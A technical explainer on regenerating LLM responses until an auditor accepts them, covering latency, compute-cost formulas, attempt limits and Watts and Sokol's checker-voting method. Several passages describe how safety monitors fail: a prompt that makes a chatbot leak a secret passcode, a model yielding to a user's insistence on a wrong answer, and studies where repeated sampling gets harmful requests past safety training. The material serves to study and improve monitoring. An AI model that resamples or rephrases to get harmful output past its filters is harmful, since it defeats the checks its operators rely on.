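# Regenerating LLM responses until an auditor accepts them: inference cost, latency and the problem of streaming output

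## The generate, audit and regenerate loop

Some of the responses a large language model generates are wrong, unsafe or unreadable by the program that has to use them. An operator can retrain the model, or leave it unchanged and add an auditor, a second program that accepts or rejects each response before it reaches the user. The auditor can be a one-line rule, a small classifier, a suite of software tests or another language model. When it rejects a response, the model generates a new one, and the loop continues until a response passes or the operator gives up.

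A rejected response takes as much computation as an accepted one, and the user has to wait for every attempt. Most of that wait is spent generating text, because language models produce it one token at a time.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the response so far. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the draw at position $t$ as $y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is all the earlier tokens of the response. Nearly all current models work this way; *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) notes diffusion models as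 an exception.

A language model responds to a prompt in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the hardware can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is available from the start. In the second, called decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, with a separate pass for each token, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory in every decode pass, and this takes up most of its time.

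In *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed five small models that take both images and text, running on a laptop graphics card. They fitted a line to the results and found that each extra output token added between 11 and 39 times as much time as an extra input token. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, an extra output token took about 12.5 milliseconds and an extra input token about 0.7. A data centre that serves many users at once will have other ratios, but providers give their customers similar advice. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* gives a rule of thumb that halving the output may halve the delay, while halving the prompt may save only 1 to 5%, except when the prompt is very long.

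The total time of a response therefore has a simple form, which Microsoft's *Performance and latency* gives as

total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × number of tokens written).

Time to first token is the delay between the request and the first piece of text the model produces, including the time spent reading the prompt. The time between tokens is the inverse of the writing speed, so 10 milliseconds a token, the example in *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026), gives one user 100 tokens a second. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models decode time as proportional to the number of output tokens, with a time per token that rises with the number of requests sharing the hardware and the length of their prompts. An operator who measures speed on an idle server will therefore underestimate every delay in the loop.

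### Streaming

By default, OpenAI generates the entire output before sending it. With streaming on, it sends the text as the model generates it. An example in OpenAI's documentation shows a joke arriving in pieces, starting with "Why", then "don't", then "scientists".

Microsoft points out that streaming shortens the wait for the first token but does not change when the last one arrives. The first wait is most of what matters to a person reading a screen, who can read the text as it appears. OpenAI calls streaming the single most effective way to reduce waiting, and puts the remaining wait at a second or less.

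An auditor that needs the complete response undermines the benefit of streaming. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, point out that when safety checks run after generation, the user waits for the whole response and then for the check. If the operator streams anyway, parts of the response reach the user unchecked. OpenAI warns its customers that partial text is harder to moderate, and if they request moderation scores with a response, it delivers them only once the full output exists. When responses are audited, time to first token is no longer a useful measure of the user's experience. A better measure is time to first visible text, the delay from the request to the first text the user sees, including any wait for an audit. This delay depends on the operator's release rule, which may be to show text after the whole response passes, after each chunk passes, or at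 once with the option of withdrawing it.

### The steps of the loop

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol describe a bare version of the loop, which they call Repeated Checking with Regeneration. The version below adds the exits that a working system needs.

1. The model writes a complete response to the prompt.
2. The auditor reads the response, usually together with the prompt, and returns a verdict. Some auditors return a score, and the operator decides how high it must be. Watts and Sokol use several copies of a language model that vote, and require a minimum number of approvals.
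3. If the auditor accepts, the user gets the response and the loop ends.
4. If the auditor rejects, the operator discards the response and the model starts again from the same prompt.
5. If the loop has reached its attempt limit, or the operator prefers not to repeat at all, the user gets a fallback, usually another model's answer or a refusal.

Steps 1 and 2 together make one attempt. The probability that the auditor accepts an attempt at a given prompt is the acceptance rate.

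Watts and Sokol tested the loop on two tasks, and it greatly reduced errors in both but didn't eliminate them. The first was a customer-service bot that held a secret passcode. One prompt made the underlying model, GPT-3.5-turbo, reveal the code in 11 of 50 responses. They then added six checkers and required four to approve each response. Collecting 1,000 accepted responses took 1,137 generations, and 32 of the accepted responses still leaked the code. In the second task, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini ended up with an incorrect answer in 62 of 100 trials. With the loop, 1,000 accepted responses needed 2,405 generations, and 15.6% of the accepted responses were wrong.

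Their version has no attempt limit, but most software sets one. *Output Refinement* documents BestOfN, a ready-made version of the loop in DSPy, an open-source library for building programs out of language model calls. The developer supplies a scoring function, a threshold and a maximum number of attempts, and BestOfN returns the first response that reaches the threshold. If none does, it returns the one with the highest score, so a developer who wants a strict gate has to account for users receiving a response below the threshold. A related function, Refine, has the model comment on what went wrong after each failure and adds the comment to the next prompt. This may raise the chance of success, but the attempts are no longer draws from the same distribution, so the simplest cost formulas don't apply.

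The DSPy examples illustrate what people audit for. One checks that an answer is a single word, another that a summary is close to 75 words long, and a third uses a language model to judge whether a statement is factually accurate. Safety filters are auditors too. Microsoft runs prompts and responses through classifiers for harmful content, and OpenAI publishes a guardrails library that by default finishes all its checks before showing any output. These filters only supply the verdict, and the application decides whether to regenerate a blocked response.

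In programming, the auditor is often a set of unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) used such tests to pick working solutions out of many samples. Tests run the code rather than just reading it, but they cover only the cases someone thought to write down.

### Why a second attempt can succeed

Regeneration is useful only because the model usually writes different text each time. It picks each token by a random draw, and one different token early on can change the rest of the response. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that asking ChatGPT the same question several times produces different answers.

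Operators control randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory yields the same response each time, though in practice commercial services still vary somewhat. A loop needs more variety, so DSPy runs every attempt at temperature 1.0. It also gives each attempt a new identifier so that a cache does not return the response that just failed. However, according to OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

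Random variation helps only when the model sometimes produces a good response. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of the problems. Calculated from each problem's own solve rate, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. More attempts help a lot with a prompt that the model gets right one time in four, but hardly at all with a prompt beyond its ability, so a cost estimate based on the average solve rate will be wrong.

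### False acceptance and false rejection

Auditors make two kinds of mistake. One is a false acceptance, in which the auditor passes a bad response, such as an airline chatbot's promise of a discount that the airline does not offer. Watts and Sokol recall that in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a discount its chatbot had promised by mistake.

A false rejection occurs when the auditor stops a good response. Suppose a gardener asks how to kill the weeds between paving stones, and a filter for violent content blocks the model's sound advice because it contains the word "kill". The gardener then either waits for another attempt, which may well contain the same word, or gets a refusal.

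A false rejection adds to the operator's bill because it triggers another generation. An operator who monitors only cost and delay will never notice a false acceptance, which saves computing by ending the loop early.

False rejections can also be systematic, and regenerating doesn't fix those. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs that check whether an agent has completed a task. For one banking task, the program written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions in the test set used that lookup, and the program rejected them all. A loop with this auditor would keep rejecting valid solutions like these until it reached its attempt limit.

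The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in research on verifiers and research on safety filters. For verifiers, a positive result is a pass, so Iyengar uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses it for code that passes its tests but still has subtle bugs. For safety filters, a positive result is the detection of harm. Yu and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 7.41% for their filter, which means that it wrongly flags about 7 in 100 safe responses. In a paper on verifiers, the same figure would mean that about 7 in 100 wrong answers are accepted. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) instead uses "Type I error" for incorrect acceptance and "Type II error" for incorrect rejection.

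### A running example

The workload below is invented. No operator measured it, and the round numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy to check.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of each answer | 400 tokens |
| Time to first token | 0.5 s |
| Writing speed | 80 tokens a second |
| Audit of a complete answer | 0.3 s, at 10% of the cost of a generation |
| Easy prompts | 90% of all prompts; 2% of responses are bad |
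| Hard prompts | 10% of all prompts; 95% of responses are bad |
| Auditor, good responses | accepts 95%, rejects 5% |
| Auditor, bad responses | accepts 5%, rejects 95% |

Generating 400 tokens at 80 tokens per second takes 5 seconds. With half a second before the first token and 0.3 seconds for the audit, one attempt takes 5.8 seconds and costs 1.1 times as much as generation alone. Without an auditor, 11.3% of first responses would be bad (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 95%), mostly from the hard prompts.

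The same figures give the acceptance rate. On an easy prompt, where 98% of responses are good, the auditor accepts 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, or 93.2% of all responses. On a hard prompt, where only 5% are good, it accepts 9.5%. This difference affects cost because, in a loop with no limit, the average number of attempts is one divided by the acceptance rate. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives this formula for what it calls retry-until-accept.

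The auditor in this example compares well with published measurements. In Watts and Sokol's passcode test, a single checker approved 95% of good responses but also 18% of bad ones. In their maths test, the figures were 73% and 21%. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Yin and colleagues rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions, about as strict as the invented auditor, but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. The assumed cost of a check is also low. For Watts and Sokol, one check cost 29% as much as a generation in the maths test and 141% as much in the passcode test, where the checkers were models of the same class as the generator and reasoned in writing before they voted. A cost of 10% assumes a smaller auditor or one that gives a one-word answer.

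The example also assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent across attempts, which is too optimistic. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If a model keeps making the same plausible mistake for some prompt, an auditor that passes 5% of bad responses overall may pass that one nearly every time.

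## Estimating the compute cost

The compute cost of a regeneration loop is the number of attempts times the cost of one attempt. An operator can find the cost of an attempt on a bill. The number of attempts depends on the acceptance rate, which varies by prompt, so an estimate based on the average rate can be far too low.

### The expected number of attempts

Take one prompt with acceptance rate $a$, and assume that each attempt passes or fails independently of the others. The loop always makes a first attempt. It makes a second only if the auditor rejects the first, which happens with probability $1-a$, and a third only if the auditor rejects both, with probability $(1-a)^2$. The expected number of attempts is the sum of these probabilities:

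$$1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{a}$$

A prompt whose responses pass half the time needs two attempts on average, and one whose responses pass a tenth of the time needs ten. The number of attempts varies a lot between runs. The hard prompts in the running workload have an acceptance rate of 0.095, so they need 10.5 attempts on average, but half of the runs finish within seven attempts and one in twenty takes more than 30.

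With an attempt limit $K$, the sum stops after $K$ terms:

$$1 + (1-a) + \dots + (1-a)^{K-1} = \frac{1-(1-a)^K}{a}$$

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses the same sum for a chain of reasoning steps that a model may retry. For a prompt that never passes, the sum gives exactly $K$ attempts, while the fraction on the right would divide by zero.

With a limit of three attempts, a hard prompt in the running workload takes 2.72 on average and an easy one takes 1.07. Most of the saving on hard prompts comes from giving up, because 74% of them reach the limit without an accepted response.

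Neither fraction holds when the model gets feedback between attempts, as in DSPy's Refine. The sum still works if you replace each power $(1-a)^k$ with the measured probability that the first $k$ attempts all fail.

### The cost of one attempt

Let $c$ be the compute an audit uses, as a fraction of the compute a generation uses, and let $a$ be the probability that the auditor accepts a response. Each attempt then uses as much compute as $1+c$ generations, and with no limit on attempts, a prompt uses as much as $(1+c)/a$ generations on average. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* generalizes this to an auditor that runs $t$ checks and accepts a response only if it passes all of them. The average is then $(1+tc)/a$, where $c$ is the compute for one check and $a$ is the probability that a response passes every check.

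In the running workload, $c$ is 0.1. In an experiment with modular arithmetic, a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra used 0.874 times as many tokens as solving the step. The answer is a single word, but GPT-6 Astra is a reasoning model and probably used most of those tokens to reason before answering. If $c$ were 0.874, an attempt in the running workload would take as much compute as 1.87 generations instead of 1.1.

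A stricter audit adds more compute than the extra checking alone, because it also rejects more responses. If the operator requires two independent approvals for every response, the audit uses as much compute as 0.2 generations instead of 0.1. But on hard prompts, half of the responses that pass a single check are bad, and a second check rejects nearly all of those. The acceptance rate falls from 9.5% to 4.75%, and the compute needed for a hard prompt rises from 11.6 generations to 25.3.

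Responses also vary in length. The expected total compute is still the expected number of attempts times the average compute per attempt, provided that the average includes rejected attempts. An operator who averages only the lengths of responses users received leaves out the rejected ones, which may well be longer.

### Why an average acceptance rate misleads

Across the running workload, the auditor accepts 84.8% of first attempts. The average is 2.02 attempts per prompt, higher than the 1.18 obtained by dividing one by 0.848.

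| Per 1,000 prompts | Acceptance rate | Attempts per prompt | Total attempts | Cost in generations, with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy prompts | 0.932 | 1.07 | 966 | 1,062 |
| 100 hard prompts | 0.095 | 10.53 | 1,053 | 1,158 |
| All prompts | 0.848 | 2.02 | 2,018 | 2,220 |
| Estimate from the average rate | 0.848 | 1.18 | 1,179 | 1,297 |

The hardest tenth of the prompts takes over half of the attempts, and the actual compute is 71% above the estimate. An estimate based on the average acceptance rate is always too low when rates vary between prompts. This follows from Jensen's inequality: the curve $1/a$ is steep near zero and much flatter near one, so prompts with low acceptance rates add far more attempts than prompts with high rates save.

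Production logs can give the acceptance rate for first attempts or for all attempts. In the unlimited loop, the auditor accepts only 1,000 of all 2,018 attempts, or 49.5%. Dividing 1 by 0.495 gives the correct figure of 2.02 attempts per accepted response. Two operators may describe the same system differently, one reporting from first attempts that "85% of responses pass" and the other reporting from the full log that "half of responses pass", but only the full log shows how much compute the system uses.

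*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* models tasks in the same way, with an easy class, a hard class and an imperfect verifier. If a share $r$ of the responses to tasks in a class are correct, and the verifier accepts a share $u$ of correct responses and rejects a share $w$ of wrong ones, it rejects a response with probability $(1-u)r + w(1-r)$. The acceptance rate is one minus this probability.

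Real prompts have a range of success rates rather than falling into two classes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts by small language models to solve 128 maths problems, and repeated attempts to get 159 harmful requests past the safety training of larger models. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all the problems, it usually shrank much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates stayed unsolved after many attempts. If the density of success rates $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$ for some positive $b$, the unsolved share after $k$ attempts falls only as $k^{-b}$.

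The same tail can make the compute a loop uses grow with its limit, $K$. The average number of attempts is the sum of the shares of prompts still without an accepted response after zero, one, two attempts and so on, up to $K-1$. When $b$ is 1 or less, that sum grows without bound as $K$ increases. Suppose acceptance rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which corresponds to $b=1$. The average number of attempts is then 2.9 with a limit of 10, 5.2 with a limit of 100 and 7.5 with a limit of 1,000, whereas an estimate based on the average acceptance rate of 0.5 would be two. Without a limit the average is infinite, even though every prompt with an acceptance rate above zero eventually gets an accepted response.

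Some workloads have no such tail. Schaeffer and colleagues found none for Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget. The running example has none either, because its auditor passes 5% of bad responses, which limits the average number of attempts for any prompt to 20. That limit depends on false acceptances, and it disappears if the auditor reliably catches the particular mistake the model keeps making.

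### Why attempts at one prompt succeed or fail together

Each rejection makes it more likely that the prompt is hard. In the running workload, a prompt picked at random has a 10% chance of being hard. That chance rises to 60% after one rejection and 95% after two. The probability that the next attempt passes therefore drops from 85% at the start to 43% after one rejection, 14% after two and 10% after three. Attempts at a given prompt are still independent, but they look linked because the operator doesn't know whether the prompt is hard, and each verdict is evidence about that.

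*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how consistently models respond to the same harmful prompt. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, at various temperatures and random seeds. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72 to 82% of prompts got the same label all 20 times.

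Some of that agreement comes from runs at temperature zero, where the text hardly varies. The five runs at temperature 1.0 are a fairer test. Llama 3.1 8B refused 79% of the time overall. All five labels agreed for 76% of prompts, compared with the roughly 31% expected if each response were an independent draw at that rate, whatever the prompt.

Responses to the same prompt varied much more on some topics than on others. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. He sorted the prompts into topics afterwards, by keyword. If an auditor rejects compliance with harmful requests, a second attempt has a real chance of passing on the copyright prompts but almost none on a prompt where the model complies every time.

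Prompts that look alike can still differ in difficulty. In the arithmetic experiment of *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, every step applied the same kind of formula to a new number, and GPT-6 Astra got 4.9% of steps wrong overall. But the rate of wrong samples varied too much between steps for a single rate to fit the data.

The auditor can also make the outcomes of attempts correlated by repeating the same mistake each time, as the program that rejected all nine valid solutions to the banking task did. The acceptance rate for a prompt therefore depends on the model and the auditor as well as the prompt, and a change to any of them makes old measurements unreliable.

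### Measuring acceptance rates by prompt class

An operator can measure acceptance rates from the auditor's verdicts alone, so predicting the compute bill doesn't require human labels. The operator does need them to find out how many accepted responses are bad.

The operator first sorts logged prompts into classes using features that software can recognise before generating a response, such as the topic, the required output format or the part of the product the prompt came from. The operator then runs a pilot on a sample of prompts from each class, making the same number of attempts at every prompt, even after the auditor accepts one, and recording each verdict and the tokens used.

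To find the cost under a limit $K$, the operator can replay the pilot. For each prompt, this means taking the recorded attempts in random order until one passes or $K$ have failed. There is also an exact formula for the average over all orders. If the auditor accepted $m$ of $n$ attempts at a prompt, the expected number of attempts is

$$\sum_{r=0}^{K-1} \binom{n-m}{r} \Big/ \binom{n}{r}$$

where each term is the chance that $r$ attempts picked from the record are all rejections. With one acceptance in ten attempts and a limit of three, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. The formula works for limits up to $n+1$. Averaging the result over prompts, rather than averaging the acceptance rates first, avoids the error in the table above.

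Most of the pilot attempts should use hard prompts. Suppose the operator in the running example makes 200 attempts in each class, each on a different prompt. For the easy class, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate is about 0.90 to 0.97, so the expected number of attempts hardly varies. For the hard class, the interval is about 0.054 to 0.136, so the expected number of attempts could be anywhere from 7 to 18 per hard prompt and from 1.7 to 2.8 per prompt across the whole workload. With 2,000 attempts in the hard class, the range for hard prompts narrows to 9 to 12.

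Acceptance rates can still vary within a class. Say that half of the hard prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.18 and the other half 0.01. The average is still 0.095, but without a limit the class needs an average of 53 attempts per prompt, five times the estimate. With a limit of ten it needs 7.2, compared with the 6.6 predicted from the class average. A limit therefore makes the number of attempts much easier to forecast, as well as smaller.

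Acceptance rates are hard to estimate for prompts with no accepted attempt, because ten rejections in a row are almost as likely at a rate of 1% as at a rate of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues address this by fitting one distribution of success rates to all the prompts, so that the fraction of rates too low to detect matches the fraction of prompts without a success. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent $b$, this cut the relative error in estimating it roughly tenfold compared with fitting a curve to the average results. Iyengar fits a similar distribution to pilots of 8 to 64 samples per task.

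Labelling individual prompts as hard takes far more attempts. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied such labels because researchers use them to choose training problems. They sampled answers to 1,023 maths problems from a model with half a billion parameters and called a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. They then used a statistical model to estimate the overlap between two separate rounds of sampling, meaning the number of problems that both rounds called hard divided by the number that at least one did. The estimated overlap was 0.63 with 8 samples per problem, 0.73 with 16 and 0.80 with about 40, and reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242. They fixed the prediction for 40 samples before testing it, and the measured overlap was slightly higher, at 0.85.

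Chakma and colleagues got an overlap of 0.88 when they pooled 128 answers per problem into one estimate, but 0.79 when they split the same number into four batches and called a problem hard only if all four batches agreed. An operator with several small pilots should therefore add up the counts instead of combining the labels. The exact numbers depend on how many prompts lie near the cutoff, so they won't carry over to another workload, but eight attempts are clearly too few to decide that a particular prompt is hopeless.

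Estimates of the auditor's mistakes need the same breakdown by class. Iyengar used a pilot to predict how much nine calls to language model judges would improve on a single call, for difficult science questions with 64 candidate answers each. Judge error rates pooled across all questions predicted a gain of 10 percentage points, while separate rates for each question predicted 4.6. The actual gain was 4.8. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, which the pooled rates did not reflect.

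A new model needs a new pilot even if the auditor stays the same, because an auditor can accept wrong answers from different models at different rates. On one set of programming problems, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

### Repeated Checking with Regeneration

Watts and Sokol turned these calculations into a method for choosing an auditor. In the August 2026 workshop version of their paper, $n$ checkers vote on each response, and the loop accepts it if at least $k$ approve. More checkers or a higher threshold can lower the failure rate, meaning the share of accepted responses that are bad, but they require more compute. The method searches for the pair of $n$ and $k$ that meets a target failure rate with the least compute.

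It needs four measurements: the share $b$ of generated responses that are bad, the approval rate $v_g$ of a single checker for good responses, the approval rate $v_b$ for bad ones, and the cost $c$ of one check relative to one generation. If each checker approves a response with probability $v$, the probability that at least $k$ of $n$ approve is

$$P(v) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} v^i (1-v)^{n-i}$$

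The acceptance rate of the whole loop follows from this, and the failure rate and the cost follow from the acceptance rate:

$$a = b\,P(v_b) + (1-b)\,P(v_g), \qquad \text{failure rate} = \frac{b\,P(v_b)}{a}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{1+nc}{a}$$

The compute cost is again $1/a$ times that of one attempt, but each attempt now includes $n$ checks. Watts and Sokol call this calculation Estimator 1. For their passcode task, it gives a failure rate of 0.2% at 7.7 times the compute cost of an unchecked response when three checkers must all approve. For their maths task, it gives 0.7% at 12 times the cost with nine checkers and six required approvals.

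Estimator 1 is optimistic because it treats all bad responses as equally easy to catch. Suppose that nine in ten bad responses have a 10% chance of passing each checker, and the remaining one in ten has a 94% chance. The average approval rate is 18.4%, the same as in the passcode task. If three checkers must all approve, the averaged formula predicts that 0.6% of bad responses get through, but the true figure is 8.4% because the convincing ones usually pass all three. This is the same mistake as averaging acceptance rates over prompts, and here it leads to underestimating failures as well as cost.

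Estimator 2 avoids the averaging. Watts and Sokol collect a sample of $M$ responses, have 50 checkers vote on each one, and calculate each response $j$'s probability $p_j$ of passing with $n$ checkers and threshold $k$. The failure rate is the sum of $p_j$ over the bad responses divided by the sum over all $M$ responses, and the cost is $1+nc$ divided by the average $p_j$. This estimator needs more data because one rare, convincing mistake can change the result, and a small sample may miss it. Watts and Sokol recommend it whenever an operator can collect enough responses.

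### The two experiments

Each experiment used a single prompt. In the maths task, the checkers saw only a problem about a quadratic equation and the final answer, so the user's insistence on a wrong answer could not sway them. In the passcode task, they read the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and another model call turned their written reasoning into a yes or a no.

Watts and Sokol set $n=6$ and $k=4$. They knew that other settings were both cheaper and safer, but they wanted enough failures to count.

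| | Maths task | Passcode task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Responses generated for 1,000 accepted | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Failure rate with the loop (95% interval) | 15.6% (13.4 to 17.8%) | 3.2% (2.3 to 4.5%) |
| Prediction of Estimator 1 | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Prediction of Estimator 2 | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Cost relative to one unchecked response | 6.61 | about 10.8 |

The paper gives no cost for the passcode task. Its formula puts the cost of an accepted response at 10.8 times that of a single generation. Each attempt consists of one generation and six checks, each check costs 1.41 times as much as a generation, and an accepted response takes 1.137 attempts on average. Checking accounts for 89% of the total cost, compared with about 64% in the maths task. Watts and Sokol suggest running the checkers one at a time and stopping once the outcome is certain, which takes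 longer but uses fewer calls.

The threshold in these experiments was probably looser than the workshop paper describes. According to the paper, a response needs four approvals out of six, but the predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% follow from the formulas only if three are enough. With four, the formulas give 3.7% and 0.35%. A 2024 preprint by Watts and Sokol, which reports the same passcode experiment, defines $k$ as the number of disapprovals needed to reject a response, so a response with three approvals and three disapprovals passes. The maths results also fit that rule. A loop that required four approvals on the maths task would use about 8.8 times the base compute by the same formulas, and should let fewer errors through.

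The passcode results also show how far off Estimator 1 can be. The checkers accepted 32 of the model's 168 leaks, or 19%, whereas Estimator 1 implies 8% when three approvals are enough to pass. Its forecast of the failure rate was closer only because the model leaked in 15% of its responses during the experiment, against 22% in the calibration sample of 50, which partly offset the error.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo were small and old by the time of the workshop. A current model might handle both prompts without any checkers, and a current checker would have different approval rates and a different price. The experiments used only one prompt per task, so they also could not test how well the estimators work on a mixture of easy and hard prompts. Watts and Sokol call the study a proof of concept and tell operators in high-stakes settings to run their own tests.

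### One failure in a trillion

On a logarithmic scale, the failure rates of the best settings fall in nearly straight lines as compute increases. Under Estimator 1, each tenfold reduction in failures adds about 3.8 times the base compute in the maths task and 3.5 times in the passcode task. Watts and Sokol extend these lines to estimate that one failure in a trillion would take 50 times the base compute in the maths task and 41 times in the passcode task. Estimator 2 gives 109 and 160 times.

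They also prove that failures keep falling exponentially as compute increases, provided that, of all the responses the model could write, the one checkers approve most often is good. The operator can then set the threshold, as a share of the votes, just below that response's approval rate and above every other response's. As the number of checkers grows, each response's share of approving votes gets closer to its approval rate, so the most-approved response passes almost every time, while the chance that any other response passes shrinks exponentially. The number of checks grows only in proportion to $n$.

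The proof bounds the compute only up to a constant factor, and for free text that factor could be enormous. If only one exact response can pass, the loop must keep regenerating until the model produces it, and a model may practically never write the same 400 tokens twice. Watts and Sokol note that in practice the threshold only has to exceed the approval rate of the most convincing bad response. The loop then discards every good response with a lower approval rate than that one, so it is practical only if plenty of good responses have higher rates.

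The condition held among the 100 maths responses and 50 passcode responses that Watts and Sokol sampled, but they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it for all possible responses. The condition fails if the model has no good response to a prompt, in which case every response the auditor accepts is bad.

More votes do not always help separate correct answers from wrong ones. Iyengar compared a single vote with a majority of nine, drawing each vote from one of eight language model judges. On maths problems, the nine votes raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but that of wrong answers rose proportionally more, from 50.7% to 53.4%. The nine votes helped on the science questions, where they cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. A threshold above a simple majority might do better on the maths problems, but only if the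 judges are more likely to accept the correct answer than the popular wrong one.

When the target failure rate is one in a trillion, even a very rare exception matters. Suppose one passcode response in 1,000 leaks the code in a form that checkers approve as often as a good response. Adding checkers can't filter out these leaks, so the failure rate never drops below about 0.13%, more than a billion times the target. A sample of 50 responses would miss the leak 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that such leaks occur at most once in a trillion responses, an operator would have to sample about three trillion responses and find none.

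## Setting a limit on attempts

Limiting attempts saves compute and reduces the number of bad answers that reach users, because each regeneration gives the auditor another chance to accept a bad response. However, a lower limit leaves more prompts unanswered.

### How bad answers accumulate

For a given prompt, let $b$ be the share of the model's responses that are bad, $f$ the false acceptance rate (the probability that the auditor accepts a bad response) and $s$ the probability that it accepts a good one. Each attempt has probability $bf$ of yielding an accepted bad response and $(1-b)s$ of yielding an accepted good one. Their sum is the acceptance rate, $a$.

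If the operator allows one attempt and then refuses, the user gets a bad response with probability $bf$. A second attempt happens with probability $1-a$ and adds $(1-a)bf$ to this. With a limit of $K$, the total is

$$bf\left[1 + (1-a) + \dots + (1-a)^{K-1}\right] = \frac{bf}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^K\right]$$

which is $bf$ times the expected number of attempts. Without a limit it rises to $bf/a$. The prompt stays unanswered with probability $(1-a)^K$. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, derives the same formulas and notes that a higher limit can never make a wrong answer less likely. Anyone able to resubmit a request gains from the same arithmetic.

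For the running workload, the formulas give these results:

| Attempt limit | Bad answers | Unanswered | Good answers | Attempts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57% | 15.2% | 84.3% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 8.6% | 90.4% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 91.2% | 1.24 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 6.1% | 91.9% | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 93.1% | 1.63 |
| None | 5.1% | 0% | 94.9% | 2.02 |

With no auditor, 11.3% of answers would be bad. A single audited attempt removes 95% of those, while the unlimited loop removes only about half. Nearly all the extra bad answers come from hard prompts. Each attempt at a hard prompt has a 4.75% chance of producing a bad response that the auditor accepts and the same chance of producing a good one that it accepts, so half the answers the unlimited loop delivers for these prompts are bad.

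If the model can never answer a prompt well, an unlimited loop will eventually deliver a bad answer. Cutting the auditor's false acceptance rate from 5% to 0.1% only raises the average number of attempts before this happens from 20 to 1,000.

### The accuracy ceiling

On a single prompt, the limit $K$ doesn't affect the quality of the answers that users receive. The share that are good is always $(1-b)s/a$. More attempts turn refusals into answers, with the same mix of good and bad as on the first attempt. The loop's accuracy can't exceed the share of good answers in that mix, however much compute the operator uses.

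An auditor's acceptance multiplies the odds that a response is good by $s/f$, which is 19 in the running workload. On an easy prompt, the odds rise from 49:1 to 931:1. On a hard prompt they start at 1:19, so they rise only to even. For 90% of the accepted answers to hard prompts to be good, $s/f$ would have to be 171. With $s$ unchanged, that would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 5% to about 0.56%.

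Across a mixture of prompts, the limit does affect quality, because the prompts that reach later attempts are mostly hard. In the running workload, 0.7% of responses accepted on the first attempt are bad, compared with 6.6% on the second, 33% on the third and 48% on the fourth.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their auditor was the set of unit tests, a few per task, that come with the short programming tasks in HumanEval and MBPP. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct by running them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

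The weaker a model was on its first attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. With these tests, several models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they regenerated. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

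One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to integers but passed because the original tests contained only integers. Wrong programs that passed also tended to be harder to read than correct ones, with worse naming and commenting.

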